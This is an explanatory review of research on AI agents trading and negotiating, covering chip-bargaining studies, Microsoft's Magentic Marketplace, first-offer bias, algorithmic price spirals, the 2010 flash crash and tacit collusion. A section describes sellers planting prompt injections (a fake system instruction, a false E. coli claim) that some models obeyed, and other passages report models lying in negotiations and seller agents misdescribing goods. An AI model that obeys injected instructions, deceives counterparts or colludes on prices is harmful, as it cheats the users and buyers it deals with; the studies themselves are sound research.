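Concessions can have a similar effect to honesty, as a Google DeepMind experiment illustrates. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had people and programs play the same trading game in groups of three. Each player starts with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everybody. For every other colour, each player has a private value between 10 cents and a dollar. If a blue chip is worth 20 cents to one player and 90 cents to another, moving it from the first to the second creates a gain of 70 cents.

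Players take turns proposing swaps, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two privately accept or decline. If both accept, the computer picks one of them at random to make the trade. The game ends after nine proposals. The researchers paid each of the 216 human participants the amount their chips had gained in value in one of their two games.

The language models were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from May 2024. The researchers also wrote a Bayesian agent, a conventional program made for this game. It assigns a probability to each value the other players might place on their chips. It proposes the swap with the highest expected profit, then rules out the values that don't fit with who accepted. The researchers compared each group's total gains with the most that a planner who knew everyone's values could have achieved without making anyone worse off.

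| Players | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% |

People and GPT-4o ended up with similar totals but played differently. In the three-colour game, people earned an average of $1.21 from each accepted proposal they made, compared with 44 cents for GPT-4o and $3.17 for the Bayesian agent. People tended to swap equal numbers of chips, which looks fair but ignores what the chips are worth to each player. GPT-4o gave away about 1.8 chips for each one it received. Gemini conceded even more in the two-colour game, where it lost an average of 30 cents on each accepted proposal it made, despite an instruction in its prompt never to propose a trade at a loss.

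GPT-4o could do well with such a generous style because it played only against copies of itself. Anything one copy gave away went to another, so the group's total didn't suffer. The generous offers also got more trades accepted. They had one drawback even within the group, because agents often committed their chips early and couldn't take a better offer later.

A Bayesian agent playing against one of these models would presumably take the extra chips and give little back, but the researchers never mixed the groups, so they couldn't measure this. Qian and colleagues suggest that developers may need to steer models away from conceding so readily.

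### Adviser, coach or delegate

In a follow-up, *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) recruited 243 people to play three games each, with a different kind of AI help in each game. The adviser suggested a move, which the player could change. The coach commented on a move the player had already drafted. The delegate moved for the player, who could read its reasons but not stop it. Players could decline the help on any turn.

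All three used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with prompts that made it better than people at this game. When only these agents played, they achieved 59.5% of the possible gains, compared with 53.7% for people in the earlier study. The last column of the table shows the share of the group's possible gains that went to a player who made all their own offers.

| Help on offer | Would choose it again | Group's share of possible gains | Share for a player making their own offers |
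| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (results from the earlier study) | 21% | 53.7% | 17.9% |
| Adviser | 44% | 54.3% | 16.2% |
| Coach | 15% | 56.3% | 19.1% |
| Delegate | 19% | 62.1% | 21.8% |

The most popular kind of help added almost nothing to participants' profits on average, and far fewer participants preferred the kind that added the most. Many who liked the adviser said it helped while leaving them in control. One participant who wanted no AI said they could make better decisions on their own.

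Players used the delegate for about half of their offers, slightly less than they used the adviser, so more frequent use doesn't explain its better results. The researchers' explanation is that the delegate proposed larger and more lopsided swaps that benefited both sides, and people tended to filter these out when they could. Players sent the adviser's offers unchanged only 71% of the time, and they kept their own draft about 70% of the time after hearing from the coach.

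These swaps also explain why players who made all their own offers might have gained from other people's delegates, since they received better proposals. They did slightly better than the players who used the delegate, who got 20.1%. As with warmth at MIT, much of the delegate's benefit seems to have gone to the other side.

The evidence for these effects is suggestive at best. The delegate's advantage for groups had a p-value of 0.033, which rose to 0.10 after the researchers corrected for testing three kinds of help. For players who made their own offers, the corrected value was 0.16. Those players also chose to go without help and may have been better traders to begin with. The data for the comparison with no help came from different people in an earlier experiment. *Choose Your Agent* describes the pay in the two studies as identical, but the earlier paper reports a base payment of $4,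 not $10.

If the estimates are right, having a delegate available was worth about 16% more to the average player, or very roughly 65 cents a game. In return, players gave up the right to veto each move. They lost little by this in a game where the computer has the exact value of each chip to its user. Giving up the veto would be riskier in a market like Project Deal, where one man ended up with a second snowboard that an adviser could have helped him avoid.

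The result also seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that agents earn more when they consult a simulated user. In the chip game, real people sometimes overruled good suggestions. A sensible compromise might be to let people veto unwanted purchases but let the agent decide the size of offers, though neither experiment tested this.

### MBA students against newer models

The language models in the MIT competition and the first chip game are now very old. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on exercises from negotiation courses at a leading American business school. To qualify, a model had to reliably walk away from a property sale with no acceptable deal, a test that some of the older shopping agents would have failed.

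In one exercise, a recruiter and a candidate negotiate a job offer with several terms. Twenty-three pairs of MBA students averaged 87.4% of the maximum joint value. Two copies of GPT-5 averaged 96.0%, and Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 also did significantly better than the students. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 80.0%, significantly worse than the students.

The researchers then added software that had each model track the talks, infer what the other side wanted and plan every round. Opus 4.5 rose to 90.3%, while GPT-5 gained only a point. With this support, no model did significantly worse than the students. NegoMate's creator had achieved something similar with a prompt. Careful preparation seems to help weaker negotiators most, and the best models now seem to do much of it without being told.

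The students also negotiated against GPT-5, in 89 sessions over the price of a property and 55 over a job offer. Those in the job-offer sessions had just had a lesson on this type of negotiation. More than 92% of the sessions in each exercise ended in a deal, and the researchers conclude that GPT-5 matched or outperformed the students. This is better evidence than the chip game of how a model performs against a negotiator unlike itself, but students from one course at one university are a narrow sample of human negotiators.

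Models that negotiated well weren't necessarily honest. *PieArena* used a judge to check the transcripts for deception and reports lie rates of about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rates for xAI's Grok models were in single digits or the low teens. Bluffing about one's limit is normal in human bargaining, and the theorem above shows why it can benefit the negotiator. Lying about the goods is riskier. A company that compares models only by the prices they achieve wouldn't find out which ones lie more.

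## Magentic Marketplace: a simulated market with agents on both sides

Microsoft researchers built Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which customers' agents search for businesses, question the businesses' agents and pay one of them. This covers the whole process of buying, whereas in the MIT competition the organisers decided which agents met. The search matters because skilful bargaining does little good if a shopper's agent picks the wrong seller.

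### The economic case

Much of the hope for such markets rests on easier communication. *The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a woman who hesitates to change her tax preparer because she would have to explain her finances again. Caterers can adapt a meal in many ways, but their websites often have only a basic contact form, and a person follows up on unusual requests. An agent that browses the website learns no more than a human visitor. If the caterers had agents too, the customer's agent could with almost no effort ask twenty of them about a wedding on a boat with three nut allergies.

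Rothschild and colleagues think this could weaken platforms such as Amazon and Expedia, which profit from bringing buyers and sellers together. But large technology companies might give away assistants that deal only with businesses they have approved. The owner of such a closed market could keep out fraud and insure users against their agents' mistakes, but could also take a large share of the profits. The alternative is an open web of agents, where any agent can approach any other.

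Shahidi and colleagues also expect agents to lower the costs of searching, communicating and making contracts. They warn that agents could cause congestion and make prices harder to compare, and they leave the net effect on people's welfare as an empirical question. Most of Rothschild's team later helped build the simulation, which is one way to start answering that question.

### How the market worked

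*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes two simulated markets, one with 33 customers and 99 businesses and the other with 100 customers and 300 businesses. Every customer and every business had its own agent. The invented businesses were Mexican restaurants in some runs and contractors in others. One customer, Alice Babel, wanted a plate of crispy flautas at a place with outdoor seating and live music.

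The agents could take five actions: search, send a message, propose an order, pay, and fetch new messages. Only customers' agents could search and pay, and only businesses' agents could propose orders. A search returned names and short descriptions, so Alice's agent had to ask restaurants about prices and live music. It then either paid for the first proposal it received or waited for others before paying for one.

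Bansal and colleagues scored each purchase by its utility to the customer:

*utility = value × fit − price*

Value is how much a fully met request is worth to the customer, in dollars. The researchers set it at twice the average price of the requested items. Fit is 1 if the order includes every requested item and the business has every requested amenity, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose flautas cost 11 dollars on average, so that Alice's value is 22 dollars. If her agent orders them for 10 dollars from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music, her utility is 22 × 1 − 10, or 12 dollars. If it orders from a restaurant that charges 9 dollars but has no live music, her utility is 22 × 0 − 9, or −9 dollars, which is worse than buying nothing. Her utility is 21 dollars lower than with the first order, even though the price is one dollar lower.

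The sum over all customers is consumer welfare, the study's main measure. It leaves out the businesses' profits. It also treats a good meal without a band as worthless, which exaggerates the harm from small mistakes.

### What the agents gained by asking

To measure the value of the conversations, the researchers compared the agents with simple rules. One rule picked the cheapest business that had the right items, without using information about amenities. The agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic beat this rule even with an ordinary search, where they wrote their own queries and got results ten at a time. They did worse than a rule that picked at random from the businesses that met the whole request.

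GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible welfare when a perfect search gave each agent the three best matches at the start. *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft's blog post about the study, reports that GPT-5 and two Claude Sonnet models also came near the maximum.

This is reasonable support for the economic case, but only where information is hard to find. Real restaurants usually publish their menus and prices. A customer who could filter a website by dish, price and live music would have found the best restaurant without asking anybody. The caterer with the contact form better illustrates what agents could add, but the simulation had nothing quite like it.

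### A hundred search results

Bansal and colleagues found that welfare fell for every model when they increased the number of search results from 3 to 100, even though agents can read far more options than people can. The table combines their percentages with approximate totals from Microsoft for the larger restaurant market, where the highest possible welfare was about $2,200.

| Model | Welfare with 3 results | Welfare with 100 results | Fall | Messages per customer with 100 results |
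| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | $1,550 | $1,450 | 4.3% | 5–10 |
| GPT-4.1 | $1,850 | $1,700 | about 8% | 5–10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $1,700 | $1,350 | about 21% | over 110 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | $2,000 | $1,100 | 44% | about 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $1,800 | $600 | 65.4% | 10–15 |

Of the five models, GPT-5 performed best with three results and second worst with a hundred. A company that tested its agent only on short lists would have chosen the wrong model for long ones.

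An agent could presumably have ignored everything after the third result, so the losses came from how the agents handled the extra options. Claude Sonnet 4 often contacted businesses that didn't sell what the customer wanted. Gemini contacted nearly every business and still lost a fifth of its welfare. Bansal and colleagues suggest that contacting more unsuitable businesses fills the agent's context with useless information and makes a poor proposal more likely to arrive first.

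Trouble with long texts, which Microsoft also suspected, is probably not the whole explanation. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave language models questions with between 5 and 160 possible answers, on subjects such as medical diagnosis. As the number of answers grew, accuracy fell and the models increasingly favoured early ones. Adding thousands of words of irrelevant text instead of more answers didn't produce the same decline. Having models choose within small groups and then compare the winners raised accuracy at 160 answers by about 20 percentage points. Most of the models tested were fairly small, but the approach would be easy to try in a shopping agent.

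### The first proposal

The order in which proposals arrived had the largest effect. In a test with three competing businesses, agents accepted the first proposal in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the market. In one set of results, GPT-4o accepted the first proposal every time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 93% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 87%.

Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the business that responds first, but the figure is rough. For GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, the first proposal won 60% of the time and the third won 13.3%, which is only a 4.5-fold advantage. The percentages reported for this test are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each is probably based on about 15 purchases.

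A business's place in the search results mattered much less. The leading models chose businesses in all three positions about equally often, although the small Qwen3-4B favoured the last. Position may affect people more than it affects most models. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found a low position bias in most of the language models it tested and a higher one in humans.

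The three businesses in the test of search positions were identical, and those in the proposal test seem to have been too. If so, an agent lost nothing by taking the first offer. The proposal test shows that agents don't wait, but it doesn't measure how much worse a first offer can be than its rivals and still win. The experiment with a hundred results suggests that agents do accept bad early offers, though poor searching could also explain that result.

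### How one agent's habit becomes the market's problem

Suppose several restaurants sell the same meal to 100 customers, each with an agent. One agent takes the first acceptable offer, and the other 99 compare offers. The restaurants have to keep their prices low to win those 99 customers, so the first offer that agent gets is probably about as good as the others, and its owner loses little and gets dinner sooner.

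Now suppose that 90 agents take the first offer and ten compare offers. A restaurant that usually answers second can win at most ten customers by cooking better or charging less, but it can win 90 by answering first. It therefore buys faster software, and so do its rivals. Soon they are competing to answer fractions of a second sooner, which makes little difference to a customer whose meal takes twenty minutes to cook. This is conflict in the sense used earlier, because all the restaurants would be better off if none of them had paid for the extra speed.

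The fastest restaurant can also raise its price. Say the meal costs 6 dollars to make. Even if the restaurant won all 100 customers at 10 dollars, its profit would be only 400 dollars. At 14 dollars it would lose the ten customers whose agents compare offers, but it would make 720 dollars from the other 90, as long as their agents still accepted the price.

The economist Peter Diamond described an extreme version in 1971. If getting a second quote is even a small burden for every buyer, each seller can charge slightly more than the others without losing customers. Once they have all raised their prices, they can do so again, until the price reaches what a monopolist would charge. Waiting is hardly a burden for a program, but an agent that never waits for a second quote gives sellers the same freedom to raise prices. These sellers don't need to coordinate, though sellers in the pricing experiments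 of a later section may be doing so.

No customer asked for this, and none is likely to notice it, since each gets a decent meal within budget. The researchers could see the pattern because their platform stored every agent's actions in a database, as Microsoft's *Market overview* explains, but an ordinary user has no such record.

Microsoft advises that agents should assist people, not replace them. But human approval might not do much to correct agents' tendency to favor the first proposal they receive, because a person shown that proposal wouldn't see the ones that had yet to arrive. The platform could instead collect proposals for ten seconds and deliver them together, so an agent that answered in one second would have no advantage over one that answered in nine. Bansal and colleagues note that small changes in a market's rules can noticeably change the results.

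### Sellers that respond

The race for speed is a prediction, because the businesses in Microsoft's simulation didn't learn from earlier sales and so couldn't discover that speed helped them sell.

Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, let sellers adapt in a simulated car-rental market. Six sellers run by language models set daily rates and fees for 200 renters, half of whom received an AI assistant. The assistant could cancel an optional extra the seller had preselected. When the sellers' terms were fixed, assistants saved their users an average of $13.70 a day. When the sellers could respond, they cut their fees but raised the daily rate by about $4.40, and the saving fell to $8.70.

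Renters without assistants spent only 38 cents more a day, with a margin of error of 94 cents, though economists had reason to fear that the higher rate would cost them more. The increase was small partly because a seller that drops a fee drops it for everyone. However, the simulated renters read the small print on 82.5% of days, while field studies find that at most 1% of real shoppers open a licence agreement. About $3.70 of the remaining saving came from renters who would have failed to book a car at all without an assistant.

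*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) used a simpler model, in which formulas based on earlier measurements stood in for real shopping agents. A platform and its sellers each learned independently how to increase their own profits, and they ended up jointly exploiting the buying agents' biases without any agreement. Results like these can depend heavily on how researchers set up the simulation. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) warns that simulated markets can produce precise-looking prices and welfare figures even when the sellers don't behave as the researchers intended.

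### False credentials, invented reviews and injected instructions

Sellers can also influence agents through what they write. Bansal and colleagues gave some businesses dishonest descriptions. One restaurant claimed a Michelin listing, another claimed 50,000 satisfied customers, and a third warned of food poisoning at nearby places. Two other descriptions used prompt injection. The basic one contained a fake system instruction to choose that restaurant. The strong one contained an emergency announcement and a claim that a named competitor had closed after an E. coli outbreak.

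| Model | False credentials and reviews | Prompt injection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Resisted | Resisted |
| GPT-4.1 | Mostly resisted | Mostly resisted |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mostly resisted | Gave in partly to the strong version |
| GPT-4o | Some effect | Paid the dishonest business every time |
| GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B | Clear effect | Paid the dishonest business every time |

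Microsoft's paper groups GPT-4.1 with the resistant models, but a caption in the company's blog post describes it as significantly more vulnerable than Gemini.

Milder claims can be worth a lot of money too. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed models two equivalent products, one with an added sentence such as "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers". They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, each of six kinds of added text won at least 95% of choices, but one could offset a price increase of only 1.6%, and another an increase of 21.4%. With the strongest text, a seller could charge about $121 for $100 headphones and still win half the sales. Favoring a product for its popularity isn't necessarily irrational, since a popularity claim can be useful information if it is true, but the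 models couldn't check the claim. Most of the models tested were also old.

Microsoft's researchers wrote the false descriptions themselves, but sellers' agents can produce their own. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) found that agents rarely invented features for a distinctive product but did so far more often when it had close substitutes. In *BazaarBench*, the simulated second-hand market, researchers told some agents to exploit other traders. The item was unavailable or in worse condition than advertised in 33.4% of those agents' completed sales, up from 15.4%. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, the share reached 55.5%. The buyers' agents included GPT-5.5, so buyers with newer models are still vulnerable to ordinary lies about the goods.

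### Do newer models still settle too early?

All the models in Microsoft's experiments are now old, and Microsoft ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning in the test with a hundred results. Later studies haven't directly repeated the reply-speed test, but two examined related behavior in newer models.

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models choose between hotels in New York. Five small or older models picked the first hotel on the list at least 88% of the time, whatever it offered. The other 23 responded to what the hotels offered, but their preferences were very different. On the same tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at $247 a night on average and Phi-4 Mini at $393. Even models from the same family differed considerably. This variety makes it harder for sellers to exploit a shared habit, unless most customers end up using the same few models.

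The second study, *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026), shares two researchers with Magentic Marketplace and is less reassuring. The researchers built nine shopping websites and gave agents requests that each had a single best product. Each website had a neutral version and a version with common sales tactics, such as sponsored listings, low-stock warnings and charges that appear late. Both versions gave the same accurate product information. Agents from five model families bought the best product 78.6% of the time on the neutral versions and 17.3% of the time on the versions with sales tactics.

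In the hardest test, the shop had 2,112 products on 88 pages. GPT-5.6 Sol, set to high reasoning, found the best product in 90% of attempts on the neutral site. With the sales tactics switched on, it failed all 50 times, each time buying an acceptable product from the first page. This is the same tendency to stop at the first acceptable option, in a much more capable model, though it isn't strictly first-proposal bias because the sellers were web pages that couldn't reply.

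More reasoning helped in smaller shops. With about 70 products per task, GPT-5.6 Sol chose correctly 51.7% of the time at low reasoning and 90% at high. For the large shop, Li and colleagues added software that made the agent write down the request before starting and gave it a tool to check, before paying, whether it had searched enough. Its success rate rose from zero to 80%, though it took about 2.6 times as long. Putting similar advice in the prompt achieved only 13.3%, so prompting is a poor substitute for building the check into the agent's software.

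## Automated price spirals: a 23-million-dollar book and the 2010 flash crash

The businesses in Magentic Marketplace couldn't learn from one another's results. When programs do react to one another, even very simple ones can push a price far from anything their owners intended. Two well-documented cases date from 2010 and 2011, long before language models could trade.

### The book about flies

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), Eisen describes reloading the page repeatedly until he worked out the pattern in the prices.

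The two sellers, called profnath and bordeebook, let software set their prices. Once a day, profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. A full round therefore multiplied both prices by

*0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684*

or a rise of about 27% a day. After *n* rounds, a book that started at $100 costs 100 × 1.2684ⁿ dollars. That is about $1,080 after ten rounds, $11,600 after 20 and more than a million after 39. When Eisen first looked, bordeebook was asking about $2.2 million. Ten rounds later, on 18 April, its price peaked at $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 for shipping.

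Each rule makes sense on its own. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than every other seller. Eisen's best guess is that bordeebook had no copy and would have to buy profnath's to fill an order, so it needed a markup. It relied on its longer record of good reviews to attract buyers. Dan Gregory, a rare-book dealer, offers another motive in *The Genetics of Book Price Design* (2011). He points out that buyers can take a higher price as a sign of a better copy or a better class of bookseller.

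Both rules worked as intended even at 23 million dollars. Profnath still had the cheapest new copy, and bordeebook still had its margin. But each rule used only the other seller's price, although used copies were listed for $35.54 on the same page. The two programs formed a feedback loop, in which each program's output was the other's input. A price change therefore came back to the program that made it, and in this case it came back larger.

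The price rises if the product of the two sellers' multipliers is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. Since profnath undercut by only 0.17%, almost any markup by bordeebook would have made the price rise. If both sellers had undercut each other by 0.17%, the price would have halved every 204 rounds. Gregory says that many used books end up at a penny this way, and the seller earns a little on the shipping.

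Both prices were on a public page, but apparently neither seller had looked by the time the spiral peaked. If it started from roughly $100, it had been running for about seven weeks by then. Eisen notes that the programs lacked a sanity check. A ceiling of, say, ten times the price of the most expensive used copy would probably have been enough.

On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's program followed with $134.97. Four days later the book was back up to $237.19, as Anderson found in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011). Somebody seems to have corrected the price but left the pricing rules unchanged. According to The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011), profnath was no longer offering the book by 26 April. Bordeebook was then asking $956.98 for a used copy, while a larger seller was asking $197.67 for one in better condition.

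The damage was small because, as far as anyone knows, nobody bought the book at these prices, so the sellers lost at most a sale. (The steady high prices in later laboratory markets are different, because customers pay them and the sellers profit.) Financial markets are more dangerous because many programs there will buy or sell at whatever price is available.

### Four and a half minutes in May 2010

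On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of 30 large American companies lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, *The Flash Crash*, 2016). The fall briefly erased $1 trillion in market value (CNNMoney, 2010). No economic news that afternoon could explain it.

The main official account is a joint report by staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. It begins with the fund company Waddell & Reed, a large investor that wanted protection against falling share prices. Markets had been nervous all day because of bad economic news from Europe. At 2:32 p.m. the company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, valued at over $4 billion. An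 E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index, so someone who sells it gains if the index falls.

The program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. This is a reasonable way to sell a lot without disturbing the market, as long as heavy trading means there are many buyers.

The first buyers included high-frequency trading firms, whose programs trade within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. Once these firms had bought more than they wanted, they began to sell, often to one another, which the staff report compares to a game of hot potato. In 14 seconds shortly before the low point, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

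All this passing around counted as trading volume. If the market trades 10,000 contracts in a minute, the fund's program sells 900 in the next. If the same contracts then change hands twice as often, it sells 1,800, although nobody new wants to own them. So the program could respond to a shortage of real buyers by selling faster.

Meanwhile, according to the staff report, the outstanding offers to buy E-minis had shrunk to less than 1% of the morning's level. With so few offers left, sales of only 1,100 contracts pushed the price down by more than 1% in about half a second. Nearly half of that drop took five thousandths of a second and came from stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level. Stop orders can form a feedback loop too, since each sale lowers the price and may set off the next order.

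At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The price rebounded almost immediately and was back at its earlier level by 2:55.

The trouble in individual shares lasted longer. Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000. Some dealers had to quote a price at all times, and when they didn't want to trade, they left a placeholder such as an offer to buy at one cent. Once the serious offers to buy had gone, other traders' programs sold at these placeholder prices. CME Group (2010), which runs the E-mini exchange, called for an end to such quotes. The exchanges later cancelled many of the most extreme trades. The platform in Quoine v B2C2 was sued for doing much the same.

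### Why people still disagree about the cause

The regulators' staffs published preliminary findings on 18 May and their final report on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. They took 147 days to explain a few minutes of trading. CFTC commissioner Chilton concluded that there was "no one culprit".

The fund's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the E-minis traded that day. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2011), in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, compared trading records from 6 May with those from the three previous days. They found that the high-frequency firms hadn't changed their pattern of trading when prices fell. If so, their programs were working normally, but their usual way of trading worked less well in that day's conditions.

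In 2015 the American government accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, placing large orders he had no intention of trading to mislead others. Aldrich and colleagues examined the E-mini order records millisecond by millisecond and found that orders of the kind attributed to Sarao were far from the current price, where imbalances between buy and sell orders had little or no connection with later price movements. They think it highly unlikely that he caused the crash, and they find the staff report's account consistent with the data. Sarao's 2016 guilty plea to spoofing and wire fraud doesn't settle what caused the crash.

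A different explanation is that the link between two markets failed. Investors could buy the S&P 500 as an E-mini in Chicago or through SPY, a fund traded on the share exchanges. Traders called arbitrageurs normally keep the two prices together by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, offer what they call suggestive evidence that this activity broke down before prices collapsed. The large seller then had to rely on the buyers in one market. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen estimates that this cost the seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, and says the true cause is still not understood.

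This is surprising for such a well-recorded event, but the records contain orders and trades without the reasons for them, and Aldrich and colleagues point out that analysts don't have the specifications of the programs involved. Agents built on language models can at least keep written reasoning, though it may not accurately explain why they acted, and anyone investigating a crash would need it from every firm.

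### What a pause can do

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts or limits trading when prices move too far too fast. The one that stopped E-mini trading is triggered when waiting stop orders would push the price beyond a set range. The American stock markets also have a market-wide breaker, which now stops trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, and for the rest of the day if it falls by 20%. In 2010 the lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow, and the crash stopped just short of it.

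CME Group credits the five-second pause with the recovery, because it let people and programs enter, change or cancel orders. Aldrich and colleagues are less sure, because they found that one of the public data feeds had been reporting SPY trades later and later. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began to label these trades as late, and the recovery started right after. Traders may have come back because they could again tell which prices were current. The researchers leave open whether the delays caused anything, or whether the feed could have recovered without the halt.

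On either account, prices recovered because some person or program could identify shares as too cheap. The two booksellers' programs had no way to check whether a price was reasonable. After a pause of five seconds or even a month, each would have gone back to multiplying the other's price. The reset to $106.23 was a much stronger measure than a pause, yet the book's price still more than doubled in four days.

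A pause in one market may also leave related markets exposed. More than three minutes after the E-mini had started trading again, Accenture's shares fell to a cent.

Most online trade doesn't pass through an exchange that could halt it. The nearest equivalent to a trading halt is a limit in each agent's own software. A bookseller could require a person's approval whenever a price rises by more than half within a week. Because the book's price was rising 27% a day, this rule would have stopped the spiral on the second day. The difficulty is choosing a limit that doesn't interrupt people so often that they start to approve everything.

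### Programs that know what a book costs

A language model setting bordeebook's prices would probably have detected that a million dollars was too much for a textbook, but perhaps only fairly late. The first rounds take the price from $100 to $127, $161 and $204, all believable for a scarce academic book. Common sense helps even less with a futures contract, because a 5% fall is not obviously absurd, especially if everyone else is selling.

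Developers can copy a model very cheaply, but agents that run on the same model can also fail together. Hammond and colleagues list these correlated failures among the risks of connecting similar agents. Suppose 100 funds each have an agent that wrongly decides to sell everything on one day in a hundred. If the mistakes are independent, about one fund sells on a typical day, and the other 99 can buy what it sells. If all the agents are copies that react to the same news in the same way, all 100 funds sell on the same day and none of them buys. Tests of a single agent would show the same 1% error rate in both cases.

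The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee also warned in April 2025 that wider use of AI could lead firms to take similar positions and amplify a shock. The committee was describing a risk, not a crash that language models had already caused. Copies of the same model don't always act alike, because their owners give them different instructions, information and budgets.

Two Federal Reserve economists, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, found more encouraging evidence when they repeated a laboratory experiment on herding with language models in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025). Each trader gets a private clue about an asset's value and sees what earlier traders did. The models relied more on their own clues than people had, which should make bubbles less likely, but they could still be led to follow the crowd when the prompt explicitly told them to maximise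 profit. The experiment tests whether agents imitate one another, but copies of one model can make the same mistake without imitation if they all misread the same news.

### Twelve requests at once

Agents can also misread one another's activity, as the fund's program did in 2010 when it treated trading volume as a sign of willing buyers. In *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), the legal scholars Jurcys and Fenwick imagine a market in which authors' agents sell licences to AI companies' agents. Twelve of the companies' agents ask to license the same work at once. The author's agent concludes that demand is high and raises the price. All twelve refuse, so the author sells nothing, although several would have paid a moderate price.

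If each of the twelve would pay up to 15 cents and the author's agent asks for 20 instead of its usual 10, the author loses twelve sales worth $1.20 in total. Twelve interested buyers would be a good reason to ask more for a single chair. But an author can sell any number of ordinary licences, so the number of requests doesn't show what each buyer would pay. It shows even less if the twelve agents are copies of one model that came across the work for the same reason.

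This is a thought experiment, and a well-designed agent could recover by lowering its price after the refusals, provided it did so before the buyers went elsewhere. In a second example from Jurcys and Fenwick, the author's agent offers a discount only after three refusals, while the buyer's agent walks away after two, so they never reach a deal, however often they meet. Jurcys and Fenwick class both examples as miscoordination, but they are closer to conflict in the sense used earlier, because the buyer and the seller want different prices. An author who never checked the transcripts would see only that no licences had sold, and might conclude that nobody wanted the work.

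## Language models that set prices in laboratory markets

The sellers of the book about flies gained nothing from their price spiral, because nobody paid 23 million dollars for it. They would have done much better if their programs had settled on a high price that customers would still pay. Economists have used simulated markets to test whether pricing programs can do this without being told to and without exchanging messages, which is called tacit collusion. They often can, but the result depends heavily on the model, the wording of its prompt and the number of sellers.

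### Why a seller might not undercut

Suppose two shops sell the same chair, which costs each of them 30 dollars. Ten customers a week will pay up to 70 dollars, and they all go to the cheaper shop. If both shops charge 70, each sells five chairs and earns 200 dollars a week. A shop that cuts its price to 69 sells all ten and earns 390. But the other shop can cut its price too, and if they keep undercutting each other, the price falls to about 30 and both earn almost nothing.

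The price can stay at 70 if each shop expects a cut to start a price war. Undercutting then brings almost 400 dollars this week and nothing afterwards, while holding the price brings 200 every week. The better choice depends on the shop's patience, which economists express as a discount factor, *δ*, the value today of a dollar that arrives one period later.

Let *C* be a seller's profit per period under collusion, *D* its profit in the period when it undercuts, and *N* its profit under competition. Holding the price is worth *C*/(1 − *δ*) in total, and undercutting is worth *D* + *δN*/(1 − *δ*). Holding is at least as good when

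*δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N)*

For the two shops, this threshold is (400 − 200)/(400 − 0), or one half. Almost any business is that patient, since at 5% interest a year, a dollar next week is worth 99.9 cents today. With *n* equal shops, each gets only 1/*n* of the collusive profit, so the threshold rises to 1 − 1/*n*, or three quarters for four shops. Programs that change prices every hour make collusion easier, because a shop that undercuts the others keeps its advantage for only an hour.

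Collusion is possible under this condition but not guaranteed. Charging 30 dollars every week is also an equilibrium, and the shops would have to reach 70 dollars without discussing it.

Researchers measure how far sellers get with a collusion index:

*index = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)*

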